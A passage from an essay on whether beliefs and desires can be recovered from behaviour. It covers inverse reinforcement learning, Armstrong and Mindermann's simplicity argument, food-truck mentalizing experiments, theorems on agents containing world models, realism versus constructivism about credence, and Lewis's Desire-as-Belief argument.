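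### Expectations without a utility function

Demski drew a different lesson from Jeffrey's theory, suggesting that an agent could have expected values for every event without having a utility function that those values are expectations of. Dora can compare the coast with the city without imagining complete worlds and scoring each one. Her estimates need only be consistent with one another, for instance by obeying the averaging rule. She would still have credences, since the rule uses them to weight her estimates.

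He gave two reasons for wanting such a theory. First, if a utility function is defined over the world as our best physics describes it, an agent has to redefine it whenever its physics improves. Second, no computable utility function can represent some preferences. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some time, however late. However many days pass without a press, someone could still press it later, so the agent could never compute that the utility of a history was 0. It might still be able to estimate how likely a press was.

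Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, agreed that the problem about physics is real but thought Jeffrey's theory gave at most a hint of a solution. Demski would still have to specify the language of the propositions and how desirabilities should change with new evidence. She also thought we could keep utility functions by defining them in terms of familiar things, such as people. The agent could then learn the finer physics as a theory of how those things behave.

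Kosoy doubted that we need preferences like the one about the button, and showed that expectations may also be impossible to compute. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button if the program ever stops. We can calculate the probability that the button is pressed within any finite number of steps, but no program can calculate the probability that it is ever pressed. So Demski's agent could not compute the value of the proposition it cares about most.

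Commenters also disagreed about which picture matches ordinary thought. One said that he judges an action by how good its possible results are and how likely each is, and that accepting Jeffrey's theory would mean pretending he never did. Another, while choosing between a video game, work and playing the piano, noticed no separation between beliefs and values. He said that coming to enjoy the piano less would feel like learning that he could no longer expect an evening of playing well with friends. An observer would probably say that his values had changed.

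## Can an observer recover beliefs and goals from behaviour?

Someone who plays the piano less than she used to may have stopped enjoying it, or may no longer expect her friends to come and listen. Savage and Bolker start from a person's complete ranking of options, but an observer usually sees only what she does. Computer scientists study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and a program learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the policy and tries to work out the reward function.

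Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let V(*s*) be the total reward an agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that, for every state *s* and action *a*,

Σ P(*s′* | *s*, chosen action) × V(*s′*) ≥ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*).

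So the chosen action must lead to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Suppose a woman turns left at a fork every day and ends up at a shop. A reward of 1 at the shop and 0 everywhere else satisfies this condition. A constant reward, such as 5 everywhere, also satisfies it, and would do so however she behaved, because it gives every state the same value.

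IISc's *Lecture 23* explains that researchers usually add a second requirement to choose between the rewards that fit the behaviour. One option is to pick the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the constant reward, under which the margin is zero. But the method infers the woman's desires by assuming that her beliefs are true, including her beliefs about where each road leads. If she turns left towards the shop because she wrongly believes that the library is there, the observer will conclude that she likes the shop.

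### Planners and rewards

People also make mistakes in planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer someone's reward function and her mistakes together. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between what she wants and what she does, including false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness.

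Suppose a woman takes her umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least three pairs of beliefs and goals fit this policy.

| Planner | Rewards in rain | Rewards when dry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | take 1, leave 0 | take 0, leave 1 | takes it in rain, leaves it when dry |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | take −1, leave 0 | take 0, leave −1 | the same |
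| Indifferent: has a fixed policy and ignores rewards | all 0 | all 0 | the same |

Under the second description, she hates carrying an umbrella in the rain and always does what she likes least. Under the third, she wants nothing. The indifferent planner would also fit any other reward function, so she could want anything.

Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If we knew that she was rational, we could narrow down her rewards by seeing what she did in other environments. Without that knowledge, an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards fits those observations too. The choice between the descriptions matters to anyone who wants to help her, because an assistant that accepted the anti-rational one would hide her umbrella when it rained, believing that she wanted to get wet.

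### Does simplicity help?

A natural reply is that the second and third descriptions are absurd and we should prefer the simplest explanation of what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is 10,000 bits long. We can turn a program for any planner and reward that fit her policy into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, a program for any such pair must be at least 9,900 bits long.

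We can turn the program for her policy into the indifferent pair by adding an instruction to output this policy whatever the reward is, and setting the reward to 0. We can turn it into the rational pair in the table by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, which is the trivial function that fitted the twitching robot. If each addition takes 100 bits, both pairs are about 10,100 bits long, so they are within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair.

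The anti-rational planner is even harder to exclude. If we negate the reward in the pair that correctly describes the woman and have the planner reverse the sign of any reward before using it, the two changes cancel. The new pair produces the same policy and is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to stay dry or get wet.

The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which instructions such as reversing a sign are short. We could instead design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair has an enormously long description, but only if we already knew which pair was correct.

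Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is far from the simplest. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. A reasonable pair has to include the strength of each of a person's biases. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that people sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

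This part of the argument is weaker. People may disagree about someone's biases even if a fairly short description of them is correct. A reward and a planner might also be the shortest way to write down a policy, just as the rules of chess and a method of searching for moves take less space than a list of what to play in every position. But even if the conjecture is false, the correct pair can't be much simpler than the absurd ones, because they are already close to the minimum complexity.

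Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Counting the time a program takes to run wouldn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but a pair whose planner is indifferent in some situations and rational in others could still pass. The reversed version of the correct pair would also pass, since a minus sign adds very little complexity to either part.

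A more promising response is to use evidence other than the policy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which will win unless he holds two particular tens. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has them. Her belief and her desire both differ between these explanations, but she makes the same call.

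Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read the program could tell which Alice it described, provided its labels meant what they seemed to. With a human brain, we would first have to find out which activity represented the cards.

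Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without such evidence, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions serve the same purpose as charity did for Davidson and Lewis. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

### The student and the food trucks

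Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people share a set of assumptions. They showed people short animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food trucks might park. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

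Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. Sixteen participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the far spot. On average, they judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck there.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the output of a Bayesian model. It considers many combinations of desires and initial beliefs, works out how likely each combination would make the student's path, and uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each combination is after seeing the path. To do this, the model has to assume that:

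- the student sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs rationally;
- each step has a small cost;
- he usually takes the action with the highest expected utility, but sometimes takes a worse one;
- his desires stay the same during the walk.

They also tested versions that left out one of these elements, and a model that predicted the ratings directly from the student's movements towards or away from each truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings across 73 animations, where 1 is a perfect fit.

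| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at predicting judgements about desires. If the student had known that the Mexican truck was absent, his walk around the building would have been pointless. The effort of walking matters for a similar reason, since a student who could walk without effort might look behind the building no matter which truck he wanted. The model based only on movements predicted judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters.

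In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food the walker preferred but couldn't see the food carts, so they had to infer the carts' positions from his path. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the model based on movements.

The student's walk doesn't determine how strong his belief and his desire were. Suppose checking the far spot lowers his utility by 1, and he will come back unless the Mexican truck is there. Checking is worthwhile if his credence that the truck is there, multiplied by how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one, is greater than 1. A credence of 0.9 and a gain of 2 give 1.8, and so do a credence of 0.2 and a gain of 9. If we made the detour longer, we would learn more about the product but not about how it divides between credence and gain. The model gives definite answers because it starts with a limited range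 of beliefs and desires, treats them as about equally likely, and averages over the combinations that fit his walk.

We could do better by changing one factor, as experimenters do with rats. If the student read a notice that the Mexican truck had arrived, his credence would be close to 1, so the longest detour he would make would show how much he would gain from going there.

The students were triangles on a screen, so the experiment measured what observers infer, not whether their inferences are correct. Baker and colleagues also made five other animations but left them out of the analysis because no rational student would have taken those paths. They accept that people may see more rationality in others than there is. The model's hypotheses did not include the anti-rational student, who hates Mexican food and always walks towards what he hates.

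### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and one systematic kind of irrationality. Its agents may discount later rewards hyperbolically, which means they divide a reward's value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and *d* is in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she now prefers to wait for the $110, though she will switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

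A woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would probably have gone to another doughnut shop that was closer to where she started. She may have wanted to go to the café until she got near the doughnuts and was tempted. Someone who foresaw this would take a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop.

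Evans and colleagues' model infers an agent's utilities, beliefs, impatience and foresight together. In one test, it was given three walks by the same agent, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the longer route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the walk to the café as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to the model's figure but also consistent with people being evenly divided.

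When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain single walks in their own words, they gave temptation as the reason less often than simpler explanations. Some thought the woman didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open, and others thought she preferred the second shop. For the longer route, some suggested she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, which works only if the utilities of doughnuts and vegetarian food fall within a narrow range. So several combinations of belief and desire still fitted her behaviour, as they did for the food trucks.

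The model also treats the utilities the woman would have without discounting as her real preferences, so the café counts as what she prefers even while she is eating a doughnut. Many people would agree with this assumption, but it doesn't come from observing her walks. Someone who thought she was most herself when the doughnuts were in front of her could use the same calculations and conclude that she really prefers the doughnuts.

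### Goals that the observer chooses

If a notice can fix the student's belief and reveal his desire, it should also be possible to fix an agent's desire and reveal its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that accept goals as instructions. The paper compares its method with planning, which finds a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a policy and a model. Its own method finds the model from a policy and a goal.

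Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a green lamp 70% of the time and a red lamp otherwise. We don't know this figure, so we have the robot choose between two doors before it presses the button ten times. If it goes through the left door, it succeeds by getting at most *r* greens. If it goes through the right door, it succeeds by getting more than *r*. We repeat this with different values of *r* and watch which door it chooses.

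| *r* | Chance of at most *r* greens | Chance of more than *r* greens | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

If the robot always chooses the best door, it will switch from right to left when *r* reaches 7, and we can infer that the chance of a green lamp is between about 0.64 and 0.74. If we ask for a hundred presses, the robot will switch at 70, and the range shrinks to between about 0.694 and 0.704. We can find the chance of every other result of every action in the same way.

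The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for all goals with up to *n* steps. Richens and colleagues prove that we can then estimate any transition probability *p* with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *p* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and about 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. They also tested a simplified method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error.

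The method needs goals with several steps. If we only ask the robot to turn on a green lamp with its next action, it has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but it would choose the same button whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the size of the probabilities from an agent that is good only at such immediate goals.

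Fixing the goal lets us choose between the rival descriptions because it leaves only the beliefs unknown. Cora's utilities could make up for her strange credences because we had to infer both from her choices between bets. Success is worth 1 to the robot and failure 0, whichever lamp comes on, so it can prefer one door only if it thinks success is more likely there. We also can't describe it as wanting to fail and having false beliefs about the lamps. To choose the right door at 6 and the left door at 7, it would have to think that "at most 6" was more likely than not and that "at most 7" was less likely than not, which is impossible.

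*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and agents that choose at random. We can still learn what a robot's policy reveals when it sometimes chooses the worse door, as long as δ is below a half. If δ is 0.1, it has to choose the right door at least 78% of the time when *r* is 6, and the left door at least 74% of the time when *r* is 7. We would have to ask many times, but we would still find the switch. The limit of a half makes sense, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose a door and then did its best would have at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

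These theorems show that the policy contains enough information to work out how the environment behaves. They don't show that the robot uses this information to make predictions. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass the same test. So would a stored function that scored each action for each goal, even though a score for a single goal mixes probability with value. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how an agent uses its model or what it knows.

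The original theorem also recovers the true probabilities, not the robot's opinion of them. Richens and colleagues have another version that recovers the robot's opinion, assuming that the robot does well by the standards of its own model. If the robot believed the lamps were equally likely, it would switch at 5, and we could infer its mistake. The robot's opinion is much closer to what we usually mean by a belief, but to recover it we have to assume that the robot has a model and mostly acts on it.

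We can't learn from either version what the robot wants when nobody gives it a goal. The method also works only if the robot cares about nothing except the goal we set. If it disliked the right door enough to choose the left one when *r* was 6, we would underestimate how likely it thinks green lamps are. Richens and colleagues exclude large effects of this kind by assuming that the robot succeeds nearly as often as possible. People don't accept goals so readily. We could ask Ada to bring back a deadly mushroom, but what she did would depend partly on whether she wanted to help us.

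We might combine the methods by assigning the robot goals to learn its model, then using that model to infer its own goals from what it does when it has no assigned goal. This would avoid the mistake about the woman who was looking for the library. But we would still need to assume that the robot plans as well for its own goals as it does for ours. Someone could instead describe it as rational when pursuing our goals and anti-rational otherwise, with the reverse of the goals we inferred. By Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, this description needs only one more short instruction, even though it sounds contrived.

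## If preferences leave beliefs open, is there still a fact about what an agent believes?

We had set the robot's goal, so we could work out how likely it thought a green lamp was, but nobody sets the foragers' goals. Ada's credence that the mushroom is edible is 0.8 and Cora's is 0.99, but Cora's utilities make up for the difference, so the two women make the same choice in every bet on the mushroom. So far we have assumed that one of them really is surer than the other, which constructivists about credence deny.

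Constructivism about credence is the view that credences are only a way of describing patterns in preferences. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". On this view, Ada's credence is 0.8 because of her preferences and our conventions for describing them, much as a class's average mark is 62 because of its pupils' marks, without the average causing any of those marks. Realism about credence, as Elliott defines it in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, is the view that credences have some psychological reality that we can't reduce to preferences, and that they help to cause preferences. A realist can therefore say that a woman's credence is 0.8 and not 0.99, even if no bet on the mushroom would show it.

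Everyday explanations seem to favour realism. If Ada pays $70 for the mushroom ticket because she is fairly sure the mushroom is edible, her confidence seems to cause the purchase. A constructivist can reply that we also say a vase broke because it was fragile, although being fragile is just being apt to break. That explanation is still useful, because we can infer from it that the vase would probably have broken if something else had hit it. Ada's confidence likewise connects this purchase with others she would make. But something about the vase's structure makes it fragile, and a realist will say that a credence is more like that structure.

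### Credences from 1 to 10

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) showed that preferences leave beliefs open even without strange utilities like Cora's. Suppose we multiply each of Ada's credences by 9 and add 1. Impossibility gets 1 and certainty gets 10. Her credence that the mushroom is edible becomes 8.2, and her credence that it is deadly becomes 2.8. These aren't probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11, and they would have to add up to 10 since she is certain that one or the other is true.

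The usual rule for expected utility doesn't work with these numbers. If Ada abstains, she goes hungry whether the mushroom is edible or deadly. We could treat this as one case, with a score of 10 × (−1) = −10, or as two, with a score of 8.2 × (−1) + 2.8 × (−1) = −11. To avoid this, we change the rule and subtract the utility of the outcome once in each case:

score = Σ [c(*E*) × u(outcome in *E*) − u(outcome in *E*)],

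where c is the new credence function and the sum runs over the cases *E*. Abstaining now gets −9 either way. Eating gets (8.2 − 1) + (−280 + 100) = −172.8. Both scores are 9 times the original ones, −1 and −19.2, and the same is true of every other act, so Ada's preferences don't change.

Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. If we want to argue from Ada's preferences that her beliefs obey the laws of probability, we could give up realism or say that only the qualitative features of her credences are real. Otherwise we need a further reason to think that 0.8 describes her mind and 8.2 doesn't, such as simplicity or how well the description fits other things we know.

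According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Zynda favoured "weak realism", which accepts at most the features that all the rival credence functions share. He argued that these functions differ on whether credences add up but agree on their order, since 8.2 is more than 2.8 just as 0.8 is more than 0.2. So it would be a fact that Ada thinks the mushroom more likely to be edible than deadly, but not that she thinks it four times as likely. He combined this with Maher's view of what attributing credences is for.

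But if utilities can depend on the state, as Cora's do, the rival descriptions differ even in how they order Ada's credences. A description of the same kind could give Ada a credence of only 0.1 that the mushroom is edible. To keep the order, Zynda needs a reason to exclude this description, and Ada's preferences can't provide one.

### Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we can't learn what credences are from a theorem about preferences. They point out that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty without changing his preferences. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he values endangering her,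 but he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, a representation theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer describe his mind.

Perhaps nobody could be in this state, because a law of psychology or the meaning of "belief" rules it out. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this would be an extra assumption, not part of the theorem. If the assumption is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and the resulting numbers describe their minds, Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against it. People often give in to temptation and do what they know is not best for them. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. Beliefs also interact with emotions, perception and memory, so Meacham and Weisberg see no reason to expect preferences alone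 to determine them. If the assumption is not meant to be empirical, they think the result is uninteresting. We could call the theorem's number Ada's "credence", but this wouldn't tell us how sure she is.

Meacham and Weisberg make a similar objection to a common argument that we *ought* to maximise expected utility. The argument is that a rational person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, so by a representation theorem she has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility. But after the blow, Holmes no longer maximises expected utility by his own credences and utilities, even though his preferences still satisfy the axioms. The argument works only if the credences and utilities the theorem assigns him are the ones he actually has. Meacham and Weisberg suggest defending such norms as we defend claims in ethics, by weighing their advantages and disadvantages and comparing them with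 our judgements about particular cases.

Constructivists don't have to accept the story about Holmes, because they deny that he could have Moriarty's credences without any corresponding preferences. They can also say that the woman who leaves the room believes the cockroach is harmless, because she would let her child pick it up and would bet a lot of money that it can't hurt her, and these preferences outweigh one flight from the desk. This seems to me a good reply, but it leaves her preferences as a whole not exactly fitting any pair of probability and utility functions. If several pairs fit about equally well, a constructivist has to accept, as Dennett did, that there is no fact about which pair is hers.

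### The monk who wants nothing

Strawson's weather watchers had desires but were not disposed to act. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences. He looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but he is indifferent between all things, so asking him to bet would not reveal how confident he is. In Ramsey's method, we find a credence by dividing one difference in utility by another. For the monk, both differences are 0, so we get 0/0, which is compatible with any credence.

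Eriksson and Hájek think that if such a monk is even conceivable, no definition of degree of belief in terms of preferences can be right. They propose to treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, which we would use to build theories of rational belief and decision without first defining it by bets or anything else.

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) argues that the monk refutes only the view that a person's credences reduce to their preferences at that moment, and he doubts that many people have held this view. One might also reply that the monk isn't conceivable, since surely he would rather see an end to suffering than get a kick in the shins. Elliott doesn't recommend this reply, because he sees no obvious contradiction in the story and thinks we can raise the same worry without the monk.

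A constructivist could ask what the monk would prefer if he began to want things, but that depends on how he began. If an avalanche frightened him out of his calm, it might also change his mind about the mountain. Lewis's remark about the faulty calculator suggests a better answer. The monk is in a state that leads most people to bet on Everest, and this makes it a belief about Everest, even though he will never bet. But a realist can accept this answer just as easily, because it attributes the belief to him on the basis of a state he is in. The answer is harder to accept for someone who thinks that only the pattern of preferences is real.

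A better argument for giving preferences a special place is that they explain why credences can have numerical values. Ramsey's method compares differences in utility, and these comparisons make it meaningful to say that one of a woman's credences is twice another, or that she is surer of rain than her brother is. Elliott accepts that people don't fit Ramsey's formula perfectly, but notes that most rivals to expected utility theory keep a similar formula and add elements such as an attitude to risk.

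If credence is primitive, we have to explain these comparisons in some other way. Suppose someone's credence is 0.5 when her brain is in one condition and 0.6 when it is in another, and nothing about how the conditions are related explains why the second belief is stronger. Elliott thinks this is possible but unlikely. Fear and surprise also depend on credence, but it isn't obvious that they could give us such an exact scale. So preferences may be essential to what credences are, even if credences are real states that cause preferences. Elliott defends a theory of this kind.

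### Changing the notation

Realists still have to decide what to say about Zynda's credence of 8.2. *Realism and representations in decision theory* distinguishes three kinds of realism, which differ in the descriptions of Ada that count as equivalent under each. The table lists five alternatives to her original credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and she prefers abstaining to eating in all of them.

| Change to Ada's credences | Edible, deadly | Score for eating | Score for abstaining | Views that treat it as equivalent |
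|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 10 | 8, 2 | −192 | −10 | scalar realism, structural realism, constructivism |
| Multiply by 9 and add 1 | 8.2, 2.8 | −172.8 | −9 | structural realism, constructivism |
| Raise 10 to the power of each | 6.31, 1.58 | 10^−19.2 | 10^−1 | structural realism, constructivism |
| Add an attitude to risk | 0.9, 0.1 | −19.2 | −1 | constructivism |
| Let utilities depend on the state | 0.99, 0.01 | −19.2 | −1 | constructivism |

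Numerical realists don't appear in the table because they think at most one set of numbers is correct. Hájek seemed to assume this when he replied to Zynda that "a non-additive measure is not a probability function". Elliott agrees, but says credences aren't functions either. He suspects they are patterns of connections between neurons, and the same pattern could have more than one accurate numerical description.

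Scalar realists hold that the unit of credence is only a convention, as it is for utility. Multiplying Ada's credences by 10 doesn't change her preferences if her utilities and the scoring rule stay fixed. So 0.8 and 8 describe the same credence, just as 1 metre and 100 centimetres describe the same length.

The next two changes in the table also require a new rule. For the powers of 10, we raise each credence to the power of the utility and multiply the results, which gives 6.31¹ × 1.58⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁹·², for eating. Structural realists think this is still only a change of notation, because we could do the same with length. A 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end make 5 metres, but we could write their lengths as 10² and 10³ and multiply them to get 10⁵. The usual equation for the force needed to stretch a spring would then give the wrong answer, because a spring at rest would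 have a stretch of 10⁰ = 1 rather than 0. A physicist would rewrite the equation, but the spring itself would not have changed.

This also answers Zynda's argument for keeping only what the rival functions share. Lengths can really add up even though one of the two ways of writing them doesn't use addition. Similarly, Ada thinks "edible" four times as likely as "deadly", and we can still recover that fact from 8.2 and 2.8 by subtracting 1 from each before dividing.

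If we could change the rule however we liked, structural realism would allow every description that fits Ada's preferences, and would be no different from constructivism. Elliott prevents this with a criterion that compares whole theories rather than two descriptions of one person. Two theories have the same structure if we can translate every combination of credences and utilities that one allows into a combination that the other allows, and back again, in such a way that:

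- we translate credences and utilities separately and number by number, so if a credence of 0.8 becomes 8.2 for one agent, it becomes 8.2 for every agent, whatever she wants;
- the translated credences and utilities always yield the same preferences as the originals.

Zynda's change passes the test. Bea had credences of 0.99 and 0.01 and a utility of −2,019 for death. The same formula translates her credences into 9.91 and 1.09 without using her utilities. Eating then scores 8.91 − 181.71 = −172.8, which is 9 times its original score.

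Cora fails the test because no formula for translating utilities number by number can turn Ada's into hers. Hunger has a utility of −1 for Ada whether the mushroom is edible or deadly, but for Cora it has a utility of −0.81 if the mushroom is edible and −20 if it is deadly. Theories with state-dependent utility can represent Ada, but as someone with a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is edible, for whom hunger is equally bad in both states. Cora therefore has a different psychology from Ada. By the same test, Flora has a different psychology from Dora, because Dora's single credence of 0.25 became 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on how much she wanted each posting.

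The description with an attitude to risk is less clear. In rank-dependent theories, we start with the utility of an act's worse outcome and add the gain from the better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely the better one is. If Ada has a credence of 0.9 that the mushroom is edible but gives this a weight of only 0.8, eating gets −100 + 0.8 × 101 = −19.2. She also has to give a credence of 0.1 a weight of 0.2, and with more events her credences might not add up as probabilities do. On the usual interpretation, this Ada is surer than the original and has an attitude to risk that the original lacks. But we could also say that the credence of 0.9 and the weighting are two parts of the state we previously described as a credence of 0.8. Elliott accepts this possibility but adds that 0.9 alone would still not mean what 0.8 meant.

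The criterion depends partly on judgements about what is sensible. Elliott admits that someone like Cora might pass under some artificial ways of matching up states and outcomes, but dismisses these as formal curiosities if they make no sense. Lewis relied on a similar judgement when he ruled out gerrymandered desires. I think we can accept this, since nobody has offered a sensible translation that turns Ada into Cora. But the criterion shows only that the two descriptions have different meanings, not which of them is true of a particular forager.

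### How could we tell Ada from Cora?

One way is to give the forager a credence that we know. Suppose she watches us put five edible and five deadly mushrooms in a bag, then draws one without looking. Both Ada and Cora should have a credence of 0.5 that it is edible. We let her choose between a bet that pays the usual small prize if the mushroom is edible and one that pays it if the mushroom is deadly. Ada won't care which bet she gets, but Cora will much prefer the bet on "deadly", which is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 to her, while the bet on "edible" is worth about 0.4.

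This assumes that Cora's strange utilities apply to mushrooms in the bag as well as to the one she found. A constructivist can also accept it, by treating her choice as one more preference and agreeing that the wider pattern fits one description better. Realists and constructivists disagree only if the two women would have the same preferences about everything.

Realists can then look at other effects of belief. Fear may be a poor guide. If fear grows with how likely and how bad the danger seems, Ada and Cora should be equally afraid of eating the mushroom, since 0.2 × 100 and 0.01 × 2,000 are both 20. Surprise should be a better guide. If the mushroom turns out to be deadly, Cora should be much more surprised than Ada, because she thought the chance of this was one in a hundred and Ada thought it was one in five. We can also ask each woman how sure she is, and find out what evidence she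 has seen. If four in five of the mushrooms she has picked in this wood were edible, we would expect her to give a probability of 0.8 that this one is too.

Someone could still insist that a forager who looks only mildly surprised is Cora, but they would have to say that she is unusually hard to surprise, that she understates her confidence when we ask her, and that she draws odd conclusions from the mushrooms she has picked. This description needs a separate excuse for each piece of evidence, whereas a credence of 0.8 explains all of it. Zynda said a realist would need a further reason of this kind, and only someone who thinks credences do more than summarise preferences can use it.

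Even so, realists shouldn't assume that every forager is like either Ada or Cora. As we saw, a forager could respond correctly to evidence while storing only the products of her credences and utilities, which are the same for both women. If nothing else in such a forager's brain kept track of how likely she thought each possibility was, a realist should agree that there was no fact about whether her credence was 0.8 or 0.99.

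## Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

Even a forager who really has a credence of 0.8 might have no desires separate from her beliefs. Her wish for a meal could itself be a belief that a meal would be good. Socrates may have held a view like this, and Schwitzgebel came close to it when he said that wanting something nearly coincides with believing it would be good. David Lewis turned the idea into an equation to test it against decision theory.

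### Lewis's equation

In *Desire as belief* (1988), Lewis defends the Humean view that "we are moved entirely by desire". His opponent thinks that nobody can believe that something would be good without wanting it. Lewis's version of this claim, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, assigns to each proposition A another proposition, Å (pronounced "A-halo"), which we can read as "A would be good". A rational agent then desires A exactly as much as she believes Å:

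V(A) = P(Å),

where V is desirability and P is credence. Since credences run from 0 to 1, we have to put desires on the same scale.

Suppose Maya's brother Tom has been offered a job abroad, and she doesn't know whether he has accepted it. Let A be "Tom takes the job". If her credence that A would be good is 0.5, the thesis implies that her desire for A has a strength of 0.5.

Lewis gave his simplest proof against the thesis in 1996. It has four steps.

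1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(Å), and this has to remain true whatever Maya learns.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, call this assumption Invariance.
3. If she learns A, Bayes' rule changes her credence in Å to P(Å | A), her earlier credence in Å given A. By the thesis, this is also the new strength of her desire for A.
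4. By Invariance, the new strength equals the old one, so P(Å | A) = P(Å). This means that A and Å are independent, and they have to stay independent after any evidence she might get.

But some evidence will make A and Å dependent. Suppose they start out independent, and Maya has a credence of 0.5 in each. A friend who knows what happened tells her, "If he turned it down, he turned down something good." This rules out only the case in which Tom refused a job that would not have been good, so Maya has learned "A or Å".

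| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Tom takes the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tom takes the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tom refuses, and taking it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
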